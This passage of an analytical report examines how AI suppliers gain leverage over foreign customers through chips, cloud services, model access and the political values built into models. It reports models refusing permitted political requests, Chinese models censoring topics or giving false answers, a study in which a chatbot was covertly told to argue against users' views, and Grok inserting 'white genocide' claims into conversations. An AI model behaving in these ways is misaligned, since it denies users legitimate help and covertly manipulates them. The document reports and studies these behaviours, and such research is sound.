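China's strategy would look much stronger if free models were bringing in paying customers. Alibaba is the company to watch, because it also offers Qwen through its own cloud service to businesses in Southeast Asia and Africa. If its cloud revenue grew fastest in the countries where developers build most on Qwen, that would be good evidence that giving models away can pay, whereas more downloads would not be.

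## What power a supplier gains over its customers

The number of customers is a poor guide to a supplier's power, because some customers can keep using a product without the supplier. Korean companies that run Qwen on their own machines could carry on as before if Alibaba closed. But the 23 million people in South Korea who use ChatGPT would lose it within minutes if OpenAI cut the country off.

### Who can better bear an interruption

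The economist Albert Hirschman explained how trade gives one country power over another in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Its central idea is the "influence effect". A dominant country can arrange its trade so that an interruption would hurt its partners more than itself, which gives them a reason not to provoke one.

Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 percent of Germany's. Hirschman thought German influence depended on how much Bulgaria gained from the trade, and on how long and painful the adjustment would be if the trade stopped. It also depended on the Bulgarian exporters who relied on German orders and would press their own government to stay on good terms with Germany.

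Suppose the hospitals of Dovania, one of Corvia's ninety customers, rent computing power from a Corvian company for $2 million a month. Without it, they would lose $50 million a month in cancelled operations. If finding a replacement takes ten months, a cut-off costs Dovania $500 million, while Corvia loses $24 million a year in revenue. Dovania's government would probably concede a good deal to avoid that. If a replacement takes a week, the cut-off costs Dovania only about $12 million, and Corvia loses the same revenue. Although the hospitals pay the same price in both cases, Corvia can gain from threatening a cut-off only if they would be slow to find a replacement.

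### Watching and cutting off

Hirschman mostly compared pairs of countries, whereas Farrell and Newman's *Weaponised interdependence* (2019) studied networks in which money, data or goods from all over the world pass through a few hubs. Hubs tend to grow because newcomers join whatever is already well connected, and because many services become more useful as more people use them. A challenger therefore has to offer a better product and also persuade many users to switch together.

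A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose guards could see every cell. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. A chokepoint is a supply that others need and cannot soon replace.

Farrell and Newman's clearest example is SWIFT, the Belgian organisation that carries payment messages between the world's banks. The United States and its European allies could use it both to gather information and to shut other countries out, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. Washington could also make American internet companies hand over information, but in Farrell and Newman's account it lacked the institutions to make them shut other countries out. So to shut a country out, a government needs jurisdiction over the company that runs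 the hub and a law that lets it order the company to do so.

Farrell and Newman exclude ordinary commodities from their theory. If a good has many suppliers and needs no network to deliver it, nobody can watch the buyers or cut them off.

### What a supplier controls after the sale

AI suppliers differ widely in what they can still do after a customer signs a contract. The times in the last column are rough estimates because few customers have had to replace an AI supplier quickly.

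| | What the supplier can withhold | What it can see | What it can change later | How long replacement takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | New chips, repairs and software updates | Almost nothing | Little, except through updates | Years, for a country shut out of the best chips |
| Cloud run by a foreign company | The whole service at once, including stored data | Who the customer is and how much computing it uses | Prices, terms and equipment | Months, or longer if the customer's programs are tied to it |
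| Closed models | The model, at once | Usually what users enter and what the model answers | The model, its safeguards and its price | Hours to weeks if a rival's model is good enough |
| Open-weight models on the user's own machines | Later versions and support | Nothing | Nothing | None needed, since the copy keeps working |
| Technical standards | Patent licences and certificates | Almost nothing | Later versions of the standard | Often a decade or more |

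Chips keep working after delivery, so a supplier that threatens to stop selling them mainly threatens the customer's future growth. That can still be serious, because a country that cannot buy more chips falls further behind each year. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argued in its advice to the Commerce Department that selling chips directly gives up "both visibility and control" as soon as they cross the border.

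In 2025 some American lawmakers proposed requiring exported chips to report their location. That July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chips it sold in China had back doors. Nvidia said they had none, but even a proposal to monitor chips can alarm buyers.

IFP wants the United States to favour cloud services run by American companies, at least in countries that are not close allies. These companies can check who their customers are, record how much computing they use, and revoke access. Cloud customers also find it harder to switch suppliers than chip buyers do, because they come to rely on the software and applications that run on the service.

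IFP recognises that many customers will dislike this, and suggests putting data centres in their own countries and using "confidential computing", hardware that protects data while a chip is processing it. These measures make it harder for the supplier to watch its customers but do little to prevent it from cutting them off. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) points out that hosting data and computing power in France might help in negotiations with Washington but wouldn't stop anyone switching off an American service.

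The supplier of a closed model can watch its customers more closely. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the model's safeguards. Anthropic admitted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this had "real costs" with customers. The US government, however, would need a legal order or the company's agreement to see this data.

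The supplier can also change the product while customers are using it. Later that month Anthropic added a new filter to Fable 5, which blocked more than 99 percent of attempts to get round the safeguards by one method. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the filter also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, so some customers were now getting worse answers to legitimate questions.

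### What the developer of an open-weight model still holds

Open-weight models are the easiest form of AI to spread and give the supplier the least power to cut anyone off, because anyone can take a copy and keep it. If Corvia's developers built into their model a way to disable every copy, fewer people would download it. Open-weight models also look a lot like the commodities that Farrell and Newman exclude, since several companies in several countries offer good ones.

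The developer can still withhold the next version. This hardly matters to a clinic that uses a model to digitise old records, because the records aren't getting harder to read. It matters much more to a bank whose software has to resist new attacks. But the bank can switch to another developer's new model, so withholding versions is a strong threat only if one country makes nearly all the good open-weight models. Alibaba's dominance among Korean derivative models is less worrying for South Korea than it looks, as long as Google and others keep publishing models of similar quality.

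A supplier can also use a licence to exclude users. In 2024 Meta's licence for the versions of Llama 3.2 that could read images gave no rights to companies based in the European Union. Such a term stops a large company with lawyers, but it cannot disable a model that has already been downloaded, and a government in a serious dispute with the developer's country might well ignore it.

Support and tools give the developer more power over customers who cannot run a model without help. A ministry might download a free model and then pay Alibaba to adapt, host and maintain it. The ministry then depends on a foreign-run cloud service, whatever the model's licence allows. If it pays an American company to host the same Chinese model, the American company can cut off its service instead.

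Chips could make the biggest difference to China's leverage over countries that use its models. If the best Chinese models ran well only on Huawei's chips, a country that built its services on those models would have to keep buying the chips, which China could withhold. At present most open-weight models work best on Nvidia's chips, so every popular free model from China probably adds a little to American leverage.

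### Why some customers cannot leave

Switching costs are the money, time and functionality a user loses by changing supplier. They are high for users of Nvidia's CUDA software. An AI chip has thousands of small processing units, and programmers have to write code that divides each calculation among them. Nvidia has offered CUDA for this purpose since 2007 and has added libraries of ready-made code tuned for its own chips. A program that calls those libraries will not run on a rival's chip until somebody translates it, and the translated version may be slower.

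Network effects make switching away from Nvidia even harder, because the code that one programmer writes for CUDA makes CUDA more useful to the next. Nvidia's licence also forbids some ways of translating CUDA programs to run on other companies' chips.

The largest customers can avoid relying on Nvidia alone. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designed itself, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon alongside Nvidia's. These companies have the engineers to rewrite their software for other chips, which a hospital in Dovania does not. AI that writes code may soon help the hospital too. If an AI agent could translate two hundred programs in a week, CUDA would keep few customers from switching, though a country would still have to find another supplier of good chips.

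Switching between models is much easier. An application sends requests to a closed model through an interface, and many model developers, including DeepSeek, have copied OpenAI's format. A programmer can often change models in a few minutes by editing a web address, an access key and a model name. Testing takes longer, because instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another. A company that has stored its files and agents with one supplier also has more to move.

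OpenAI's June 2024 announcement that it would block developers in China starting on 9 July was a good test of a supplier's power. OpenAI had never officially served the country, so these developers had been using its models through workarounds. Within days, Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu (now Z.AI) were offering them free tokens and help with switching. American chip controls began nearly two years before the announcement, yet China still cannot make enough good chips to replace Nvidia's.

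The power of a closed model's supplier therefore depends on how much worse the next best model is. By Raschka's measure, a country that lost every American closed model in December could download Kimi K3.1 Pro and be about three months behind, if it had the chips to run the model. This would be a nuisance for most offices and worse for anyone defending computer networks, since Chinese models have been further behind in hacking. If American models were two years ahead in everything, losing them would be a disaster for a modern economy, and Washington would have far more leverage than it has now.

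### Standards, and rules from a country that supplies little

Technical standards create switching costs because products from different companies have to work together, as in the smart factories that Xi offered to help the BRICS countries build. Whoever owns patents that a standard requires can charge others to use them, as Qualcomm did with mobile phones, or sometimes refuse to license them.

A supplier gains much less power from a free standard than from a product it can withhold. In 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a way of connecting AI models to databases and other tools. OpenAI and Google adopted it the next year, and Anthropic then handed it to an independent foundation. The protocol spread partly because nobody needed Anthropic's permission to use it, but that also left Anthropic with almost nothing to withhold. American and Chinese officials who hope to spread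 their country's standards face a similar choice between wide adoption and control.

A large buyer can also set rules without supplying much. The European Union has about 5 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and its AI companies are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, according to *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). But it has 440 million consumers and about 17 percent of the world's output. Its AI Act binds any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever it is based, and allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

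Companies sometimes apply European rules everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. Scholars call this the Brussels effect. By Hirschman's reasoning, the buyer has the power here, because the seller would suffer more from losing the market than the market would from losing the seller. Negele and colleagues think rising training costs could strengthen Europe's position, because American developers will need foreign customers to earn the money back. They suggest the EU could ask for guaranteed access to frontier models in return for access to its market.

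The seller can refuse, however. Apple launched an upgraded Siri in 2026 without offering it in the EU, and blamed European rules that require its products to work with competitors'. The European Commission replied that the rules did not prevent a launch and that it had rejected Apple's request for an 18-month exemption. Both Apple and its European users lost something. The larger the gap between the best models and the rest, the more Europe would lose by letting a developer stay out of its market.

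### Chips as a reward and a punishment

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. China's best hope of replacing the chips is Huawei, which reportedly made about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Chinese firms imported about a million American ones in 2024, according to Negele and colleagues, so the controls did not stop the trade. They have still slowed Chinese developers, and the American rule of November 2026 on chips in foreign data centres seems to have slowed them further. The controls deny China a capability, but they have not made Beijing change its policies.

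The controls also depend on companies outside the United States. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The laser system in these machines has 457,329 parts, and Nikon and Canon spent billions trying to build such machines and failed. This should give the Netherlands enormous leverage, but it has used it mostly as Washington wished, blocking sales of the machines to China under American pressure. Part of ASML's laser business is in the United States, so American export law applies to the company, and Europe relies on the United States for its defence. Farrell and Newman's point about jurisdiction is hard to apply here because two governments have authority over the same hub and one is much stronger.

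Offering chips has sometimes worked better than refusing them. In December 2023 the head of G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, said it would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. The following April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. This is about the clearest case so far of AI supply changing a foreign partner's behaviour, and the United States achieved it without cutting off supply. It helped that G42 wanted many chips and China had none as good to sell.

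### The eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, it received a US order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that it came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

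The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find flaws in software. Anthropic said less capable models, including a Chinese one, could find the same flaws. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Users regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the commitments Anthropic made in exchange. The company agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models, report malicious activity, and give officials earlier access to its most powerful models. Washington got these concessions from an American company and asked foreign governments for nothing. The episode is therefore evidence that Washington can cut foreign governments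 off, but it doesn't show whether they would comply with its demands to keep their access.

We also can't learn much from this case about how much damage a cut-off would do, because the models had been on sale for only three days and hardly anyone can have come to depend on them. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. A government that wanted to put pressure on Belmar would have to cut off the systems Belmar's clinics had used for years, and it would want to do that without cutting off its own hospitals.

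Even so, the order shows that the US government evidently can now use export control law to make American companies cut other countries off from AI models, and that it can do so in an afternoon. Farrell and Newman found that it had no institutions for making American internet companies do the same.

### When a software supplier cuts off a customer

Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, in July 2025. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 percent of Nayara, and the EU had sanctioned the refiner on 18 July. Employees could no longer use Outlook or Teams. Nayara temporarily turned to an Indian provider, Rediff, for its communications, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*.

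Nayara also sued Microsoft. WorldECR (2025) reported that the Delhi High Court issued a notice on a Monday and that Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) adds that Nayara had cut production, but attributes this to a shortage of storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts, which were evidently bigger problems than losing email.

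Europe supplies little of the world's office software, but it was able to put pressure on an Indian company through Microsoft, an American one, because Microsoft has a large European business to protect. Microsoft also has a large business in India, so an Indian court could press it in the other direction. A global supplier answers to several governments, which makes it a less dependable way for any one of them to exert power abroad.

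The facts are less clear in the case of the International Criminal Court. President Trump imposed sanctions on its prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, and the Associated Press later reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped serving the court (JusticeInfo reports both claims). Techzine reported that Microsoft had disconnected Khan's account but kept serving the court, so both claims may be true. The court kept its email either way, but other European institutions began to wonder whether they could lose theirs.

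A supplier can also withdraw services on its own judgement. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reviewing press allegations about how the unit used them (Smith, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). No government had ordered it to. A state that rents computing power from a foreign company therefore has to worry about the company's employees, shareholders and reputation as well as the company's home government.

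### How Europe responded

Threats give customers a reason to find other suppliers or build what they need themselves. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes European politicians reacting to the Fable 5 order with panic and anxiety. Many called for "sovereign AI", meaning that a country controls the models, computing power and data it depends on. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. A German member of the European Parliament wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada and Singapore.

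The Commission had published its main response, the Technological Sovereignty Package, on 3 June, nine days before the order. The package's aims include tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, and the order made it much easier to argue for. GMF's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*, a newsletter from a transatlantic think tank, explains that one of the proposed laws would grade cloud and AI systems on four levels of sovereignty, to make sure no supplier has a "kill switch" for sensitive public services. Westerners designed this kind of policy with China's Huawei in mind, and Europe is now applying it to the United States.

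The package is weaker than its name suggests. It calls for about €422 billion of investment over a decade, but the Commission has not settled who will pay. Only around 10 percent of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European sovereignty, and the rest would stay open to any supplier. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and blamed American pressure. GMF expects many of the provisions to take effect only after Trump leaves office.

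European businesses have their own reasons to stay with American suppliers. Fortune (2026) cites a survey in which 46 percent of British organisations said political instability was pushing them to keep AI work in their home market, but 43 percent of the organisations surveyed said cost and performance mattered more than sovereignty. Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, trails the American laboratories, and eWeek's *Europe’s AI Sovereignty Push Gains Urgency After Anthropic Restrictions* notes that European AI companies rely on American-controlled chips and cloud services. Governments are hedging too. Germany and the EU joined Pax Silica, the American initiative on AI supply chains, in the same month as the Fable 5 order, according to GPPi.

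How far Europe has to go depends on the definition of sovereignty. Tugendhat and Ahlberg's *The New Bipolar World of AI* defines it as a country's ability to design, train and run its own foundational systems without anyone's permission. Europe is nowhere near that. Thorsten Holz, a German computer security researcher quoted in The Decoder, thinks sovereignty means being able to keep using critical technology during a conflict, which is a much cheaper goal. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, doubts that closing a small gap with American models is worth the cost of an all-out race. She would rather see Europe develop smaller models that need less electricity.

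Holz's version makes more sense for most countries, because a customer can remove much of a supplier's leverage without replacing the supplier. Suppose Dovania's hospitals continue renting from Corvia but also keep a downloaded model and some spare machines that can do four-fifths of the work. A ten-month cut-off would then cost them $100 million instead of $500 million, and Corvia would still lose its customer. At $3 million a year, the backup would be worth paying for even if a cut-off were unlikely.

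Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton business school, told Nolan that by acting alone the United States might increase its leverage in the short term but encourage allies to reduce their dependence later. How soon they can do so varies by layer. A European bank could have a second model ready within weeks, but moving its cloud services might take a year. Both that second model and Mistral's next one would probably run on Nvidia's chips, and nothing in the Commission's package will change that soon.

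## Do the values built into models carry influence?

A supplier might gain influence over its customers without threatening them. If Belmar's pupils learn history from Corvian models, they may grow up seeing the world a little more as Corvia does. CNAS counts influence over the world's information as one way AGI could bring power, and people make similar claims about the models on sale now. Tews (2025), in *Washington Working to Expand AI Globally*, praised the American exports programme for offering other countries AI "built on American values of transparency, accountability, and innovation". Americans who worry about Chinese models expect them to spread the Communist Party's values in the same way.

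For the values built into models to carry influence, models from different countries have to treat politics differently, the differences have to survive when foreigners adapt the models and use them in their own languages, and they have to change what people think or do. The evidence is good on the first point, mixed on the second and thin on the third.

### How values get into a model

A language model picks up opinions from the text it is trained on, so a government that controls its country's newspapers has some influence over models, including foreign ones. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a large public collection of training text, matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. That was 1.64 percent of the collection's Chinese-language documents,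 but the share was as high as 24 percent among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

Developers then train the model on people's judgements of which answers are better, so it learns the preferences of whoever does the judging or writes the judges' instructions. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chat models, and most came out left of centre. Five models without this training did not come out left of centre, but their answers were too incoherent for the comparison to prove much.

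Some developers also write down the behaviour they want. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. It explains how they should act and why, and Anthropic uses it in training. The company also tries to make Claude politically even-handed, and reports a score of 94 percent on its own test (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*).

Chinese law sets some of the values built into the country's models. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes rules from 2023 that require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Before offering a chatbot to the public, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, which audits how models answer political questions. By November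 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

The American government's rules are narrower. In July 2025, on the same day he signed the order promoting AI exports, President Trump signed another called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A company can still sell a different version to everyone else.

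A company can also put a filter around a finished model to block some questions before they reach the model or some answers before they reach the user. Unlike behavior learned in training, the filter is not included when someone downloads the weights.

### What Chinese models won't discuss

Pan and Xu, of Stanford and Princeton, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, a hundred times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 percent of the time, with DeepSeek refusing about 36 percent. None of the five American models refused more than 3 percent of the time.

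Some of the answers were worse than refusals because they were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models.

The gap in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which points to censorship rather than the Chinese models simply being worse at answering questions. The study's main weakness is its age, since three of the four Chinese models date from 2023. One of those, ChatGLM, came out before the content rules took effect and had the lowest refusal rate of the four.

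CAISI, a US government body, tested newer models and reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American ones did. The rates were fairly low. DeepSeek V3.1 followed the party line in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

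CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the programme to export American AI. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". His department has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Pan and Xu, who don't, also found heavy censorship. CAISI published another censorship test in December 2025, but its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capability and cost.

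In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity in three versions that differed only in location: Chinese cities such as Beijing and Shanghai, foreign cities such as Washington and Atlanta, and invented places. The Chinese models were much more likely to refuse the version set in China, whereas general caution about politics would have led them to treat all three alike.

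The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than help with expressing an opinion, even when the gathering would support the government. Research has found that China's human censors have the same priority, often leaving complaints alone but deleting posts that could bring a crowd together.

Liu and colleagues compared four Chinese models with four American ones and found no clear evidence that Chinese models refuse political requests more often in general. The Chinese group seemed to refuse more often, but about a quarter of the possible ways of dividing the eight models into two groups of four would have produced a difference at least as large. The difference also disappeared without two of the American models, GPT-4o and Gemini. The Chinese models do reliably share a set of sensitive subjects related to China.

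A model's built-in values can confuse people who measure safety by counting refusals. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will help spread political claims for an influence campaign. Models from two Chinese laboratories refused fairly often, partly because they avoided criticism of China, including claims that appear in mainstream Western news. Ten of the 19 models treated such claims much like any other political topic.

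### American models and foreign governments

American models sometimes refuse to criticise foreign governments too. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about what people may post, asked ten models from DeepSeek and five American companies to write flyers and poems criticising political leaders. The board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found that the models refused 34 percent of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14 percent about freer ones.

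Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer against Xi Jinping but wrote all five against Donald Trump. Google's Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticise the king of Thailand because it could not "violate lèse-majesté laws", although the Board sent its requests from Australia, where Thai law does not apply. The test used few prompts and can't show why the models behaved this way. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, so the problem was avoidable.

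Waight and colleagues found a different foreign influence on American models. They asked the models the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. The answer in Chinese was more favourable 88 percent of the time for Claude Opus and 84 percent for GPT-4o. In a comparison of 37 countries, models tended to describe a government more favourably in the local language than in English if the country had less press freedom.

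To test whether state media could make a model more favourable to the Chinese government, researchers further trained Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on Chinese state-scripted news. After 6,400 articles, nearly 80 percent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. After 64,000, it described China as democratic, according to Osmonbekov. The experiment doesn't prove that state media shaped Claude or GPT-4o, whose training data is secret. But both models could complete distinctive phrases from state media, so their training data probably included some of it.

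If state media has this effect, Beijing can influence foreign models without exporting its own, just by publishing a great deal of text and keeping other text off the internet.

It is also hard to say what values an American model would export. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They then had each model rate how favourable its own descriptions were. They did not assume any position was neutral.

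Models from different regions favoured different people. Western models, for instance, were relatively favourable towards figures associated with equality, minority groups and human rights. But American models also differed significantly from one another on progressive values, and Chinese models aimed at foreign customers differed from those aimed at Chinese ones. A foreign ministry that chose Google's Gemini in late 2024 would have got a noticeably more progressive model than some of its American rivals. The American government promotes American AI abroad but considers some of it too "woke" for its own offices.

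### What survives abroad

Many foreign developers run Chinese models themselves or reach them through another company's service, which can remove part of the censorship. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused 20 financial questions when tested through Moonshot's own service, mostly because the accompanying documents named Chinese political leaders. The model answered all 20 through another company's service, so the refusals evidently came from a filter. Across eight models from Chinese providers, refusals made up only 0.08 percent of attempts, so most analysts would hardly notice them.

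Other restrictions are in the weights, so people who download a model get them too. Liu and colleagues also found extra refusals about China among open-weight models. DeepSeek's R1 showed signs of censorship in several languages, and these carried over to smaller models that developers trained on its answers, according to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that product makers can pass on such restrictions without their users knowing.

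Further training for a different purpose does not necessarily remove the values built into a model. Sunflower, a Ugandan model built on Qwen, still gave pro-Beijing answers after it was trained on Ugandan text.

A developer who wants to remove the restrictions often can. Rozado moved a model to chosen points on the political spectrum with modest amounts of training data. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to discuss subjects censored in China. Perplexity had experts list about 300 such subjects, then collected some 40,000 prompts about them.

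Perplexity's method works best on restrictions that people know about. Refusals are easy to find because they are explicit, but an answer that leaves out an important fact looks like any other answer to someone who doesn't already know that fact. A small company adapting Qwen for hospital bookings has no reason to look for such omissions.

The user's language matters as well. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. CAISI found hardly any censorship in Spanish and Arabic. Pan and Xu found that a model's country of origin affected refusals more than the language of the question did, but they mostly tested older models.

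In Waight's experiment with Llama 2, training on Chinese state media also changed the answers in other languages, most in those with writing systems similar to Chinese. Chinese speakers in Malaysia or Singapore are therefore probably more exposed to Beijing's views through these models than Spanish speakers in Peru. This limits what China can gain in the African and Latin American markets where it hopes its cheap models will spread.

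Political restrictions can also drive customers away, as they helped to do with Sunflower's developers. When a state controls its models' answers about itself, the models become less attractive to some foreigners, and the state loses any other influence those customers would have brought.

### Whether models change people's minds

AI can be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI systems changed more minds than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the humans had chosen the issue, prepared in advance and stood to win £1,000. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

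The AI's main advantage was producing a lot of relevant information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length.

These people had agreed to discuss a subject with somebody who wanted to persuade them, unlike someone who asks a foreign chatbot for a soup recipe. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something much closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot that could search the web, write code and plan trips, and paid registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it.

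After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of those two groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

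| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Range the true change probably lies in | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |
| Typical number of words about the subject, per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The covert effect on this question was so small that it might have been zero. On a broader three-question scale, it was barely statistically detectable, at about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

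One reason is that the chatbot had few openings to raise basic income, and did so in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. After five weeks, the researchers began adding economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40 percent of the group never got the argument. Even the people who did get it moved only about a fifth as far as people in the open conversation, by the researchers' estimate. Another reason is that a passing remark leaves little room for the information that makes AI persuasive.

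Even these restrained hints made people in the covert group slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A cruder effort would be even more obvious. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball, and newspapers soon reported it.

A model that leans towards its home country's views should persuade even less than the chatbot in this experiment, because nobody has told it to look for chances to argue. The effect could be larger in real life, since people may use the same model for years and a company could train a model to persuade instead of just instructing it to. The experiment also covered only one issue in one country. But weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over the eight weeks, and Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which they expected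 opinions to be easy to move. They would expect a smaller effect on a subject that people already argue about.

An effect of 1 point could still decide a close election. To try this, a foreign government would need the developer's cooperation, and outsiders could catch it by regularly asking the model the same questions and looking for changes.

Hackenburg's results are more worrying when people seek out political conversations, or when someone sends a chatbot to start them. In those cases, the model's country of origin matters less than who gives it instructions. Velez and colleagues tested a DeepSeek model and an Anthropic model in separate one-off conversations about basic income. Both models argued for whichever side the researchers assigned and shifted opinion a good deal.

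Models from the same country also differ in how well they persuade. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven American models on 19,145 people and found that Claude models were the most persuasive. If Corvia gives away a persuasive open-weight model, a political party in Belmar can use it to campaign against Corvia.

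### Omissions and recommendations

Models can affect decisions without persuading anyone. Suppose Belmar's asylum office uses a Corvian model to summarise applications, and a Corvian trade unionist applies after the police in Corvia break up her strike. The model writes that she left "after a workplace dispute". The official has no particular opinion of Corvia before or after reading this. He rejects the application because the summary contains no reason to accept it.

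The model in this example shapes a default, which is what people get if they don't ask for something else. A default could be the events in a history lesson, the precedents in a note for a judge, or the first three suppliers a purchasing assistant lists. The political scientist Margaret Roberts, whose work Liu and colleagues draw on, found that censorship in China often works by making information inconvenient to find. Most people don't try to get around it, although determined people do.

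The experiments on persuasion provide little evidence about this kind of influence. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of adding an argument, whereas Chinese models censor mostly by leaving things out. Someone who has never heard of Liu Xiaobo would not report a change of opinion about him.

There is good evidence that models give slanted answers by default. Besides the refusals and inventions that Pan and Xu found, *DeepSeek for healthcare* gives an example from public health. When researchers asked DeepSeek about lead poisoning in Shaanxi province, it supported suppressing the parents who had protested and defended restricting news coverage to prevent "unnecessary social panic". A health official who asked it how to handle a similar scandal might get bad advice.

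Studies like these record what models write, but not what a teacher, a judge or an office worker then does with it, so they don't show whether any official has taken such advice. A better test would give half the caseworkers in an agency one country's model and the other half another country's, then compare their decisions. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that foreign models are shaping decisions in schools and courts is plausible but unproven.

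Defaults probably matter most where one organisation chooses a model for many people. An activist whose chatbot refuses to write a flyer can quickly try another, while a pupil whose education ministry has put one AI tutor in every classroom may not know that alternatives exist. The Oversight Board makes the related point that companies and governments that build on these models may spread restrictions they never chose and don't know about.

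Even if these omissions affect decisions, they give the supplier limited power. They may spare China some criticism over Xinjiang or Taiwan, but they don't let Beijing force Belmar to lower a tariff or host a naval base.

### What importing countries complain about

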